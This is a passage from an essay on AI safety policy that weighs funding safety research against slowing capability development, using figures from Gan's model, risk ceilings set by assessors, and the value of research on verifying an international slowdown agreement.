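Governments might feel less need to slow development if they could point to a large research budget. Suppose a programme would cut the total risk *H* in Gan's scenario by 30%, while a slowdown would cut it by 50%. The chance of catastrophe would fall from 75% to 62% with the programme alone, to 50% with the slowdown alone, and to 38% with both if their effects multiplied. A programme that led a government to abandon the slowdown would therefore make things worse, even if the research worked as intended.

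This is a serious objection to unconditional pledges, which may be worth little, as OpenAI's 20% promise shows. The objection is weaker against a programme with a risk ceiling, because a company that funded research still couldn't continue until assessors accepted that its risk was low enough. The companies would put pressure on the assessors, as the AI Futures Project acknowledges, but refusing to fund research wouldn't remove that pressure and would leave the assessors with worse methods.

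### Time or money

Some people would accept all this and still say that the programme should try to gain time. If the important steps have to happen one after another, more money can't make up for having too few years. Gan's model includes a mild version of this, because half of ordinary learning continues without dedicated computing power and depends only on how much time passes.

In the model, halving the share of computing power for capability research delays the final system by 4.1 months. At the ordinary rate of learning, this delay lowers the risk from that system by about 30%, not counting the danger of spending longer with earlier systems. Tripling safety's share for the full 18 months lowers the final system's risk by about 43%. So in this scenario, spending more on safety can reduce that risk as much as a moderate delay, but only because Gan assumes that researchers can turn extra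 computing power into knowledge immediately.

As the budget grows, slowing capability research becomes a better way to reduce risk than taking more computing power from customers. When customers give up services worth 69% of what they would have received over the period, spending the whole budget on safety research lowers the chance of catastrophe to 30%. If the regulator may also slow capability research, the chance falls to 21%, with a delay of less than three months. By then customers have so little computing power left that taking more would deprive them of very valuable services.

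Some companies may already do better to take computing power for extra safety research from capability research rather than from customers. Gan calculates that this is the better choice once capability research uses more than 64% of a lab's computing power. In the first half of 2026, at least 73% of Anthropic's spending on computing power went to uses other than serving paying customers, according to its accounts. That figure includes free users and the company's own use of its models, so research's share could be below 64%. Still, it suggests that cutting capability research could give a safety programme both more time and more computing power.

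The time available depends on other countries. The AI Futures Project estimates that China would take about a year to catch up if American companies stopped, so American rules alone could provide about a year. An international agreement might provide several years, or decades. A programme that expects to need a long sequence of new ideas should therefore also fund research on ways to verify such an agreement, such as hardware that lets each side confirm what the other's data centres are doing. This research would not make a safety case cheaper, but it might give the people trying to do so enough time to finish.
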